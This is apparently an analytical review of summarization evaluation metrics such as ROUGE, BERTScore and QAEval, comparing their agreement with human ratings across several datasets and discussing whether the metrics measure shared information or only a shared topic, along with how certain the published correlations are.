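| Metric | System-level τ, TAC'08 | System-level τ, TAC'09 | System-level τ, SummEval | Summary-level r, TAC'08 | Summary-level r, TAC'09 | Summary-level r, SummEval |
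|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid Method (manual) | 0.70 | 0.70 | – | 0.59 | 0.59 | – |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| MoverScore | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| APES | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| QAEval, exact match | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| QAEval, token F1 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

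The 58 systems of TAC'08 form 1,653 pairs. Ignoring ties, QAEval with exact match puts about 12% of these pairs in the wrong order, compared with 15% for the Pyramid Method and about 16.5% for ROUGE-2. The gap between QAEval and ROUGE is wider on SummEval, where QAEval misorders 14 of the 120 pairs and ROUGE-1 misorders 30. Their Spearman correlations on SummEval are 0.91 and 0.62, respectively.

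For single summaries on TAC'08, the exact match version of QAEval reaches a Pearson correlation of 0.33 with human ratings, against 0.49 for ROUGE-1. The token F1 version comes close to ROUGE-1 at 0.46. Deutsch and colleagues recommend the token F1 version because it does better on single summaries and the two versions rank systems about equally well.

On TAC'09, exact match has a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.70, below ROUGE-1's 0.83, although its τ of 0.69 is higher than ROUGE-1's. A single outlying system causes the low Pearson correlation. Without that system, Pearson's r rises to 0.92 for exact match and 0.93 for token F1.

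### Why averaging helps QAEval

Deutsch and colleagues attribute the contrast between the summary and system levels to the number of questions. Each TAC summary has about 110 questions, but each system has more than 5,000, which they say is enough for most mistakes to cancel out. APES shows the same contrast.

ROUGE also averages over the same documents, so the explanation holds only if QAEval's errors are more random than ROUGE's and favour particular systems less. Deutsch and colleagues found some support for this when they increased the number of references on TAC'08 from one to four. QAEval's summary-level Pearson correlation rose by 0.15, or 49%, while ROUGE's rose by 18% and the Pyramid Method's by 19%. Extra references add questions, but they also cover more of the facts a good summary might include. The Pyramid Method's gain probably comes mostly from better coverage, and QAEval's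 much larger gain suggests that its errors are also cancelling out.

Zhang and Bansal (2021) provide clearer evidence in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, where they tested 15 existing metrics alongside their own. They calculated system-level correlations both on all 100 REALSumm articles and as an average over five separate sets of 20 articles.

| Metric | System-level r, 20 articles | System-level r, 100 articles | Gain |
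|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| QAEval, exact match | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| QAEval, token F1 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.19 |

All the metrics agree better with the judges when scores are averaged over many summaries, partly because the human averages also become steadier, but QAEval improves the most. BERTScore improves the least, which suggests that more of its disagreement with the judges is consistent bias. QAEval is therefore a poor choice for a small test set, particularly with one short reference per article.

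A model is unlikely to find facts in a summary better than a trained annotator, so averaging doesn't explain how QAEval could match the Pyramid Method. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that the questions must cover the references better than the SCUs do. But exact match and token F1 use the same questions, and exact match, the cruder metric, has the higher τ on TAC'08, so coverage can't be the only influence. The choice of human ratings also matters, because a metric can predict responsiveness grades better than the Pyramid Method without being better at detecting facts.

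### The advice to report ROUGE as well

Deutsch and colleagues advise against replacing ROUGE with QAEval, even if QAEval comes to match ROUGE on single summaries. They recommend reporting one metric of each kind because the two seem to measure different things. On the TAC'08 summaries, the ROUGE variants all correlate with one another at 0.80 or higher, but they correlate with QAEval at only about 0.62 for token F1 and 0.47 for exact match.

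A low correlation between two metrics can also mean that one of them is noisy. Exact match has the lower correlation with ROUGE and the lower summary-level correlation with human grades, so at least some of its independence from ROUGE is probably noise. A better test, which Deutsch and colleagues leave to future work, would be whether a combination of ROUGE and QAEval agrees with people more closely than either does alone.

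### Adding BERTScore to the comparison

The original QAEval tables do not include BERTScore. Deutsch and colleagues used MoverScore instead because its reported correlations were better. In 2022, Deutsch and Roth published results for BERTScore, ROUGE and QAEval on the same data. The table shows Kendall's τ.

| Metric | System level, TAC'08 | System level, SummEval | Summary level, TAC'08 | Summary level, SummEval |
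|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| QAEval, token F1 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

MoverScore was a poor substitute for BERTScore. Its system-level τ on SummEval was 0.42, while BERTScore's is 0.75. BERTScore gets 15 pairs of systems wrong and QAEval gets 14 wrong, so QAEval's lead over metrics that compare embeddings is much smaller than it had seemed. On single summaries, BERTScore is slightly ahead of QAEval in both datasets.

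On TAC'08, neither metric has a real advantage over ROUGE-2. QAEval's results there are a little lower than in the original paper, at 0.74 instead of 0.76 for exact match and 0.68 instead of 0.71 for token F1, while the ROUGE results are the same. Deutsch and Roth do not explain the drop, which is small but removes most of token F1's lead over ROUGE-2.

On SummEval, both metrics match human rankings of systems much better than ROUGE does. For single summaries, they are only modestly better than ROUGE, and their agreement with human ratings is low. BERTScore's τ of 0.27 means that, ignoring ties, it orders about 36% of pairs differently from human raters, compared with 43% for ROUGE-2 and 50% for guessing.

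### SummEval's original table

BERTScore did much worse in the first test on SummEval. Fabbri and colleagues compared system-level scores with all four of the experts' ratings, and the table gives Kendall's τ for two of them.

| Metric | Relevance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.16 | −0.19 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| MoverScore | 0.29 | −0.03 |
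| ROUGE-1 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| chrF | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Length of the summary | 0.16 | 0.43 |

For relevance, BERTScore's F1 ranks only one more pair of systems correctly than ROUGE-1 does. The best metric is chrF, which doesn't use a language model. For coherence, no metric scores higher than chrF, which scores 0.40.

In the consistency column, BERTScore's precision puts about 60% of pairs in the wrong order and its recall about 17%. This doesn't mean that recall detects factual errors. Summaries copied from the article contain few errors, and those from extractive systems also tend to be long, which helps recall and hurts precision. The average length of the stretches that a summary copies from its article has a τ of 0.65 with consistency, about the same as BERTScore's recall, even though it uses no reference. Fabbri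 and colleagues likewise attribute the high correlations with consistency to how much the systems copied. Twelve of the systems have average consistency grades between 4.82 and 4.99, so the order of nearly half of the pairs depends on very small differences.

### Why the two SummEval results differ

BERTScore's τ with relevance is 0.43 in one table and 0.75 in the other, although both tables use the same experts' grades. The set-ups differ in several ways, and neither paper tests these differences one at a time. The published numbers still rule out some explanations for the gap.

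Fabbri and colleagues describe 16 systems, but their correlations with relevance are all multiples of 1/68, as they would be with 17 systems. Their table of expert grades also lists 17 sets of summaries, including two from versions of Pegasus. Deutsch and Roth used 16 systems. A seventeenth adds 16 pairs of systems to compare. If BERTScore ordered all 16 pairs wrongly, its τ would fall from 0.75 to 0.54, still well above the 0.43 that Fabbri and colleagues report. The extra system could explain the smaller changes in ROUGE and MoverScore, but not the change in BERTScore.

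Deutsch and Roth report a single BERTScore without saying whether it is precision, recall or F1. In Fabbri and colleagues' set-up, F1 correlated best with relevance ratings, so using precision or recall instead would have lowered the correlation further.

Each rated article comes with its original highlights and ten more summaries written by crowd workers (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020, *Summarization Repository*). The original table uses all eleven as references, while Deutsch and Roth used only the highlights. The ten extra references could considerably change how BERTScore ranks systems.

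Another table by Fabbri and colleagues can be used to check this. It lists average scores for 15 of the graded systems on the full CNN/DailyMail test set, which has one reference per article. The BERTScores in this table put 35 of the 105 pairs in a different order from the relevance grades, for a τ of 0.33. Deutsch and Roth's BERTScore gets only 15 of 120 pairs wrong. The same check on ROUGE-1 gives 32 errors, close to the 30 in Deutsch and Roth's results, so using the full test set instead of the 100 graded articles seems to make little difference. The number of references alone therefore does not explain BERTScore's improvement.

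The baseline that copies the article's first three sentences accounts for 11 of the 35 errors. It has the fourth-highest relevance grade of the 15 systems but the lowest BERTScore. Its summaries average 87 words, compared with about 60 for the three systems the experts rated highest, so low precision may partly explain its low BERTScore.

**The embedding model and the software** are the most likely remaining causes of the difference. Fabbri and colleagues used their own toolkit and say only that the embeddings came from BERT. Deutsch and Roth used the library they introduced in *SacreROUGE* (2020), which runs the official versions of existing metrics. The official BERTScore software uses the large version of RoBERTa for English by default, according to *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, and Deutsch and Roth chose the same model when they used BERTScore to verify answers. A better embedding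 model would fit the evidence from translation that the model matters more than the matching method. But nobody has shown that it caused the difference here, and several causes may have combined, including the use of recall with a single reference.

Until someone reruns both set-ups, 0.75 is evidence only of what BERTScore can achieve on SummEval with one configuration.

### REALSumm, where ROUGE does best

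REALSumm also consists of CNN/DailyMail summaries, but of the eight metrics that Bhandari and colleagues tested on it, ROUGE-2 was the best at ranking systems. On the TAC data, the best were MoverScore and JS-2, a measure of how much the bigram frequencies of two texts differ. On REALSumm's extractive systems, those two correlated with the human scores at only about 0.1 or less. Bhandari and colleagues also checked how often each metric showed a significant difference between two systems when the human scores did. ROUGE-2 again did best on REALSumm, and JS-2 did best on TAC'09. They warn that metrics may overfit to the datasets on which researchers develop them.

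Zhang and Bansal tested QAEval, which Bhandari and colleagues did not. On all 100 articles, the system-level Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.96 for ROUGE-2, 0.91 for both ROUGE-1 and QAEval with token F1, 0.79 for BERTScore and 0.44 for MoverScore.

Length may explain part of the reversal. REALSumm's human scores measure only recall, so both groups of researchers used the recall version of every metric that has one. MoverScore has none, and JS-2 treats the two texts symmetrically. This difference hardly matters on TAC, where all summaries have the same 100-word limit, but systems for CNN/DailyMail have no such limit, and the average lengths in Fabbri and colleagues' collection range from 52 to 115 words. A longer summary has room for more SCUs and more of the reference's words, so ROUGE recall and the human score can rise together. Length doesn't explain BERTScore's lower correlation,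 because both groups used its recall.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that on REALSumm's extractive systems, most metrics were better at comparing summaries of one article than at comparing systems. The gap was largest for MoverScore, which had a correlation of 0.74 at the summary level and 0.05 at the system level. This can happen when systems have nearly the same average quality. Their summaries of one article may still differ a lot, but a metric's bias can easily outweigh the small differences between the systems' averages.

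The negative summary-level correlations that Bhandari and colleagues report on TAC'09 for BERTScore, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L look unreliable. Zhang and Bansal obtained 0.70 for BERTScore and 0.69 for ROUGE-1 on the TAC'09 Pyramid scores, and Deutsch and colleagues obtained 0.54 for ROUGE-1 on responsiveness. A difference in how Bhandari and colleagues prepared the data or the scores seems more likely than a real failure of all three metrics.

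### Stratified and random sampling

In their statistical analysis of metrics, Deutsch and colleagues found that correlations were generally higher on REALSumm than on SummEval, with narrower confidence intervals. They suspect the difference comes from how the articles were chosen. SummEval uses a random sample, while REALSumm uses a sample stratified to cover the whole range of metric scores. They argue that stratification produced a mix of good and bad summaries that is easier to rank but less typical of real data.

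The sampling procedure only weakly supports this argument. Within each of their five bins, Bhandari and colleagues also sorted the articles by how much the systems' scores differed, cut the bin into four equal groups, and drew one article from each. Because the groups are equal in size, every article has about the same chance of selection, so the sample should resemble the full test set at least as closely as a random sample would. They did not draw extra articles on which the systems differed widely, which would have made the systems easier to rank.

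A random sample of 100 articles might happen to include too few on which the systems differ, which would lower the correlations. Stratification should mainly protect against this. It could make REALSumm's results somewhat more stable, but there is no obvious reason for it to raise the correlations on average.

The human ratings are a more likely cause. REALSumm's workers checked each summary against the same reference that the metrics use, while SummEval's experts judged summaries against the article. Deutsch and colleagues also used ROUGE recall on REALSumm and ROUGE F1 on SummEval.

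TAC'09 has both kinds of rating, so it offers a partial test. QAEval with token F1 has a system-level Spearman correlation of 0.89 with responsiveness, and ROUGE-2 has 0.84. Zhang and Bansal found a correlation of 0.95 with Pyramid scores for both metrics. They also included the update summaries, which doubled the number of inputs, so the rating method is not the only difference between the two comparisons.

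### Patterns across the datasets

The table below gives Pearson correlations from Deutsch and Roth for TAC'08 and SummEval, and from Zhang and Bansal for the other datasets. Zhang and Bansal created PyrXSum, which contains ten systems' summaries of 100 XSum articles. Crowd workers checked the summaries for SCUs.

| Dataset | Human standard | Level | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | QAEval, token F1 |
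|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC'08 | Responsiveness | System | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| SummEval | Relevance | System | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| TAC'09 | Pyramid | System | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| REALSumm | SCUs | System | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| PyrXSum | SCUs | System | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| TAC'08 | Responsiveness | Summary | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| SummEval | Relevance | Summary | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
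| TAC'09 | Pyramid | Summary | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| REALSumm | SCUs | Summary | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| PyrXSum | SCUs | Summary | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

QAEval is never better than BERTScore at the summary level. At the system level, neither is consistently ahead of the other.

Whether BERTScore and QAEval do better than ROUGE depends on how people judged the summaries. When judges gave an overall grade, QAEval's system rankings agreed with theirs better than ROUGE-2's did on both datasets, and BERTScore's did on one. When judges counted the facts from the references that appeared in each summary, ROUGE-2 had the highest system-level correlation in all three comparisons, although its lead was only 0.01 on TAC'09.

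## Whether the scores reflect shared information or a shared topic

Correlations show how closely a metric agrees with human ratings, but not why. A summary can resemble its reference because both state the same facts, or only because both are about the same topic. *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (Deutsch and Roth, 2021) illustrates the difference with the reference "Federer beat Nadal yesterday". The candidate "Nadal lost to Federer" gives the same information, apart from the date, while "Federer and Nadal's match was close" is on the same topic but leaves out who won.

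ROUGE-1 recall is 0.5 for both candidates because each contains "Federer" and "Nadal", two of the reference's four words. QAEval should be able to distinguish them, since "Who beat Nadal yesterday?" has an answer in the first candidate but not in the second.

### Scores as links between words

Deutsch and Roth compare the metrics by writing each score as a set of weighted links between words in the reference and words in the candidate. ROUGE-1 links identical words, gives every link a weight of 1, and allows each word only one link. BERTScore's recall links each reference word to the most similar candidate word and uses their similarity as the weight. For both metrics, recall is the sum of the weights divided by the number of words in the reference.

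The Pyramid annotations show which of these links join matching facts. If A is the set of all links and W adds up their weights, the share of the score that comes from shared facts is

$$\text{Share} = \frac{W(A_{\text{SCU}})}{W(A)}$$

where $A_{\text{SCU}}$ contains only the links whose two words belong to the same SCU.

Suppose the reference is "Federer beat Nadal. The match lasted five hours." and the candidate is "Federer beat Nadal. The crowd waited five hours for the match." ROUGE-1 matches seven of the reference's eight words, for a recall of 0.88. Only three of those seven words (43%), "Federer", "beat" and "Nadal", belong to a fact that both texts state.

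QAEval also fits this scheme. Each question links a noun phrase in the reference to the answer found in the candidate, weighted by the token F1 of the two phrases. The table shows the results for the TAC'08 summaries.

| Metric | Average share from SCU matches | Summaries with a share below 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 25% | 51% | 45% | 4% | 0% |
| BERTScore | 15% | 83% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
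| QAEval, token F1 | 42% | 36% | 18% | 24% | 22% |

The figure for ROUGE-1 is an upper bound. When a word occurs several times, ROUGE-1 doesn't determine which occurrences to link, so Deutsch and Roth chose the links that gave the highest share.

QAEval has the highest average share of its score coming from shared SCUs, but the share varies widely between summaries. It is at least half for 46% of summaries and less than a quarter for 36%. One reason may be that QAEval scores each summary on only about 15 questions, so a few wrong answers can change the share a lot.

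Deutsch and Roth also used an automatic parser to sort the links of ROUGE-1 and BERTScore by grammar. They counted a link as an information match if it belonged to a matching combination of a verb with its subject, its object or both. Topic matches were links between content words of the same kind, such as nouns, verbs, names or numbers, and links between words in noun phrases. They ran the test on TAC'08 and on CNN/DailyMail summaries from two abstractive systems.

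| Type of match | ROUGE-1, TAC'08 | BERTScore, TAC'08 | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 70.6% | 57.9% | 75.0% | 59.2% |
| Stopwords ("the", "of" and so on) | 54.6% | 32.4% | 48.4% | 28.7% |
| Information | 2.2% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% for ROUGE-1 because the types overlap. For example, "the" in "the trampoline" is both a stopword and part of a noun phrase. Matches of a complete subject, verb and object account for 0.3% of ROUGE-1 and 0.1% of BERTScore on TAC'08. Deutsch and Roth conclude that both scores mostly estimate whether two summaries discuss the same topics.

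### Problems with the shares

The grammatical test misses a great deal of shared information. Deutsch and Roth give "Nadal lost to Federer" as an example of a candidate that shares information with the reference, but the test would find none. The subject of "beat" in the reference is Federer and the subject of "lost" is Nadal, so the verb-subject pairs don't match, and "lost" has no direct object. The test also ignores facts expressed without a verb, such as the nationality in "the Turkish journalist". Deutsch and Roth acknowledge this gap but doubt that filling it would change the results much. However, SCU matches explain 25% of ROUGE-1 on the same TAC'08 summaries, over ten times as much as grammatical matches do, so the SCU test is the better evidence.

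That test assumes the annotators marked every fact. Deutsch and Roth accept this assumption and treat any two phrases without a common SCU as different in meaning. But about a fifth of Deutsch and colleagues' handwritten questions concerned details that no SCU covered. If a candidate repeats such a detail, the test counts the match as sharing no information, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher for all three metrics.

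QAEval also has an advantage that has little to do with understanding facts. It links only noun phrases, while more than half of ROUGE-1's score comes from stopwords, which can match anywhere. If no stopword matches fell within a shared SCU, about 55% (25/45) of the other matches would, compared with 42% for QAEval. If stopword matches fell within shared SCUs as often as other matches, the figure for the other matches would be 25%. The true value is probably in between, so a version of ROUGE-1 without stopwords might come close to QAEval. Deutsch and Roth note that such versions exist, but they analysed the standard one because it is much more common.

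BERTScore has the opposite handicap, because its recall must link every word of the reference to a word in the candidate, even when the candidate contains nothing related. If a candidate covers a fifth of the reference's facts, about four fifths of the links have no matching fact in the candidate. Since TAC'08 summaries answer only about 14% of the questions, an average share of 15% may be close to the most that BERTScore's recall could reach. The low share is still a good reason not to read a BERTScore as the proportion of information two texts share, but it doesn't show that BERTScore matches words badly.

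More importantly, shared facts can make up a small part of each summary's score and still explain why one summary scores higher than another. Suppose two summaries each get 40 points from topic words, but one gets 5 points from shared facts and the other gets 10. Facts make up only 11% and 20% of the two scores but account for the whole difference between them. In real summaries, the points from topic words also vary, so explaining differences in score requires knowing how much each part varies, not just its average share.

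The first version of the study, *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (2020), compares two systems on CNN/DailyMail, using ROUGE-1 and a stricter score that counts only matches of a complete subject, verb and object. The newer system scored higher on both, with 41.9 against 39.2 on ROUGE-1 and 7.1 against 5.8 on the stricter score. The system that shared more information with the references therefore also had the higher ROUGE-1 score, although very little of that score came from such subject-verb-object matches. With only two systems, this agreement could easily be a coincidence.

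In the 2020 version of their paper, Deutsch and Roth did not analyse QAEval and concluded that researchers had not yet found a reliable metric for information quality. In the 2021 version, they added QAEval and called the results preliminary evidence in its favour. Deutsch and Roth are two of QAEval's three developers. The SCU annotations came with the TAC data, but Deutsch and Roth chose which versions of the metrics to compare. A replication by other researchers, with stopwords removed from ROUGE, would make the result more convincing.

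### Comparing metrics with ROUGE and the Pyramid Method

Most other metrics are harder to write as links between words, so Deutsch and Roth tested them indirectly. They treated the Pyramid score as the standard for shared information and calculated each metric's summary-level Pearson correlation with it and with ROUGE-1. A metric that correlates much more strongly with ROUGE-1 than with the Pyramid score probably has the same weakness as ROUGE-1. The last column, which is not in their table, divides the ROUGE-1 correlation by the Pyramid correlation.

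| Metric | Correlation with ROUGE-1 | Correlation with Pyramid score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| METEOR | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| MoverScore | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| PyrEval (an automated Pyramid Method) | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| QAEval, token F1 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

Deutsch and Roth point out that the gap between the two correlations is only 0.02 for QAEval, compared with 0.15 for BERTScore. The gap is small only because QAEval agrees less with ROUGE-1. Its correlation with the Pyramid is 0.57, slightly below those of ROUGE-1 and BERTScore.

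Random errors would also shrink the gap, since a noisy metric correlates less with everything. PyrEval has the second-smallest gap, 0.12, and the lowest correlation with both. The ratio of the two correlations is a fairer measure because independent noise reduces both by the same factor. QAEval has a ratio of 0.97, while the other ten metrics in the full table range from 0.68 to 0.80. Noise alone can't explain this result, and QAEval seems to measure something that the overlap metrics mostly don't.

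Despite that difference, QAEval predicted Pyramid scores only about as well as ROUGE-2 and BERTScore at the system level on TAC'09, where averaging removes much of the noise.

### Why a topic score can predict human ratings

ROUGE correlates highly with human ratings, even though it may mostly measure topic. Deutsch and Roth's explanation is that comparing topics is enough to predict the ratings well. To test this, they calculated ROUGE on TAC'08 using only the words in noun phrases. This score can't distinguish "Federer beat Nadal" from "Nadal beat Federer".

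| Version of ROUGE-1 | Summary-level r | Summary-level ρ | System-level r | System-level ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Noun phrases only | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The noun-phrase version agrees with the responsiveness grades almost as well as full ROUGE does, but Deutsch and Roth stress that the noun-phrase version is clearly not a good metric. A metric can correlate well with ratings because it measures something that usually accompanies information, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that it measures information itself.

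Noun phrases do carry some information. "The February assassination" names an event and its date, and a summary that contains the phrase probably reports the killing. If a summary describes people, places and events correctly, knowing which ones it mentions may be most of what one needs to grade it. The TAC'08 systems copied their sentences from news articles, so they were unlikely to swap a winner and a loser. A system that writes its own sentences can mention all the right names and still misreport what happened, and the TAC'08 correlations provide little evidence about how the metrics would score such a summary.

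Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* that correlation is not enough to validate a metric. They say the score should also fall when a text loses relevant information, and should not rise when someone rewrites the text without adding any. When language models were prompted to grade texts against a reference, their grades had Spearman correlations of 0.40 to 0.48 with SummEval's human ratings, averaged over the four qualities, compared with 0.25 for BERTScore and 0.11 for ROUGE-L. But across seven datasets, rewriting raised the language models' grades in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the model. Xu and colleagues did not run these tests on BERTScore or ROUGE-L, so the results support the general argument but don't show how either metric would do.

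Some apparent failures in such tests may not be real failures. On SummEval, one of the language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded new summaries based only on the headline and first paragraph higher than the original summaries. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure because the new summaries draw on less of the article. But journalists put the main news first, and SummEval's experts gave high relevance grades to a baseline that just copies the first three sentences, so some of the new summaries may have been better than the originals.

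### Scores for wrong and off-topic texts

A more direct test is to change the information while keeping the topic the same. *MATCHA* (Li, Etoglu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a metric of the same name, scored a correct and an incorrect text against the same reference. For the reference "Growth is not affected by caffeine consumption", BERTScore gives 82.0 to the correct text, "Drinking coffee does not affect your growth", and 77.2 to the incorrect one, "Drinking coffee will stunt your growth". The table shows average scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

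| Dataset | What is wrong with the incorrect text | BERTScore, correct | BERTScore, incorrect | ROUGE-1, correct | ROUGE-1, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | Contradicts the reference | 83.1 | 79.3 | 41.3 | 28.6 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Contradicts the reference | 84.1 | 80.6 | 45.3 | 34.7 |
| TruthfulQA (answers) | Wrong answer to the same question | 83.8 | 81.3 | 45.1 | 38.9 |
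| COCO (captions) | Unrelated caption | 83.0 | 73.3 | 27.1 | 12.5 |
| NEWTS (news summaries) | Unrelated sentence | 73.4 | 66.1 | 19.2 | 8.7 |

BERTScore falls by 7 to 10 points when the text is unrelated but by only 2.5 to 4 points when it is on topic but wrong. ROUGE-1 loses more than half of its score on unrelated texts and 14% to 31% on contradictions and wrong answers. Both metrics react more strongly to a change of topic than to a false statement, as Deutsch and Roth's analysis would suggest. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in more than the type of error. NEWTS, the only dataset with summaries, tests topic alone, because the reference is a full summary and the "correct" text is just a sentence stating its topic.

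Li and colleagues conclude that BERTScore can hide basic errors because it gives nearly identical scores to correct and contradictory texts. The gaps are small partly because raw BERTScore values fall in a narrow range, where even unrelated sentences score highly. Li and colleagues also used the middle of each metric's scale as the cut-off between correct and incorrect texts. With that cut-off, BERTScore did no better than giving every text the same label, but a cut-off suited to its actual range might have worked better. A 3-point gap is enough to rank two texts correctly if scores vary little for other reasons, but averages don't show whether they do.

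*Do Methods Support the Claims?* (2026) used BERTScore to compare human reviews of research papers with a language model's reviews of either the same paper or a different one. For every paper tested, the score was higher when both reviews were of the same paper. Reviews of different papers usually differ in topic, so this result shows only that BERTScore can recognize a shared topic.

The separation was much weaker for answers to questions from the online forum Reddit. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) scored five language models' answers to 11,528 questions against the replies people had posted, then repeated the test after swapping the answers between questions. Raw BERTScore F1 was 85.3 to 86.6 for the real pairs, only one to three points higher than for the swapped ones. Rescaling widened the gap to between 6 and 13 points. The questions had a median of 14 replies, and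 BERTScore keeps the highest score, so even a swapped answer had many chances to resemble a reply.

Krishnappa and colleagues also found that differences in answer length could look like differences in quality. The five models' BERTScore precision appeared to differ by up to 0.63 standard deviations, but the difference shrank to 0.09 once the researchers controlled for answer length.

*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) describes a test that changed the facts in reference summaries but kept the topic and most of the wording. GPT-4o put a factual error into every sentence by replacing a few words, and ROUGE-L and BERTScore barely fell. One would expect this from metrics that average over all the words, since most of the words stayed the same. According to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), in a 2021 test called GO FIGURE, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L sometimes gave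 higher scores to summaries with more errors.

*A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) reports how often each metric scored an original summary above a damaged copy. BERTScore did so in 60% of cases when the researchers shuffled words, dropped words or used BERT to replace them. ROUGE-1 always gave the original and the shuffled copy the same score, because both contain the same words. ROUGE-2 did best on shuffled and replaced words. The 60% figure is a poor result for BERTScore, which passed similar tests by He and colleagues, although those tests only required the average score to fall.

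*Information Satisfaction* (2026) found that ROUGE and other overlap metrics fell steadily as more unrelated sentences were added to a summary. BERTScore and SummaQA, another question-answering metric, failed the test because their correlation with the amount of added text was undefined. A correlation is undefined when one of the two quantities doesn't change, which would be odd for BERTScore because extra words should alter its precision. The summaries may have already exceeded the software's 512-token limit, causing it to discard the added sentences.

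Neither Li and colleagues nor Krishnappa and colleagues tested QAEval. Its design suggests that it would give low scores to summaries on the wrong topic or with the wrong names, but that changing a verb or adding unrelated sentences at the end might hardly affect the score.

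## How certain the correlations are, and whether they hold for systems of similar quality

A system-level correlation on SummEval measures how well a metric ranked 16 particular systems on 100 articles. The correlation could be quite different for the other systems and articles that people will use the metric on. People also usually want to compare systems that are close in quality, and for those the metric probably agrees with human ratings less than the published figures suggest.

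### Why 16 systems give only a rough estimate

Sixteen systems form 120 pairs, but these are weaker evidence than their number suggests because each system belongs to 15 of them. Suppose a researcher replaces a system that a metric orders correctly against all the others with one that it orders wrongly every time. Fifteen pairs go from right to wrong, and τ falls by 0.25, which equals BERTScore's lead over ROUGE-1 on SummEval in Deutsch and Roth's results (0.75 against 0.50).

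Fisher's approximation, which gave the intervals above for translations and captions, gives an interval of about 0.09 to 0.68 for ROUGE-2's τ of 0.43 on SummEval. But it assumes the scores follow a normal distribution. In their 2021 statistical analysis, Deutsch and colleagues found that for 11 of 13 metrics, including QAEval, the system averages on SummEval failed a test of this assumption. It is also unclear whether the approximation applies to summary-level correlations, which are averages of correlations.

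### Resampling systems and articles

Deutsch and colleagues therefore used the bootstrap, which treats the rated data as a stand-in for all the data that researchers might have collected. For SummEval, it works as follows:

1. Draw 16 systems at random from the 16, allowing repeats. On average, a draw contains only about ten different systems.
2. Draw 100 articles from the 100 in the same way.
3. Calculate the correlation from the scores of the drawn systems on the drawn articles.
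4. Repeat many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

One can also resample only the articles to estimate how much the correlation would vary if the same systems summarized other articles. Resampling only the systems estimates how much it would vary if other systems summarized the same articles.

To see which method works best, Deutsch and colleagues split each dataset's systems and inputs into random halves. They calculated a 95% interval for QAEval's Pearson correlation from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. The table shows how often it did in 1,000 trials.

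| Method | System level, TAC'08 | System level, SummEval | System level, REALSumm | Summary level, TAC'08 | Summary level, SummEval | Summary level, REALSumm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's approximation | 72% | 87% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Resampling inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% | 70% | 73% | 62% |
| Resampling systems | 76% | 81% | 80% | 72% | 73% | 72% |
| Resampling both | 82% | 98% | 94% | 92% | 93% | 88% |

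The recommended method is to resample both the systems and the input articles, because its confidence intervals come closest to containing the true correlation 95% of the time. Only the summary-level Fisher intervals come closer, and they are too wide to be useful. Resampling the articles alone does worst at the system level, so the choice of systems causes more of the uncertainty there than the choice of articles.

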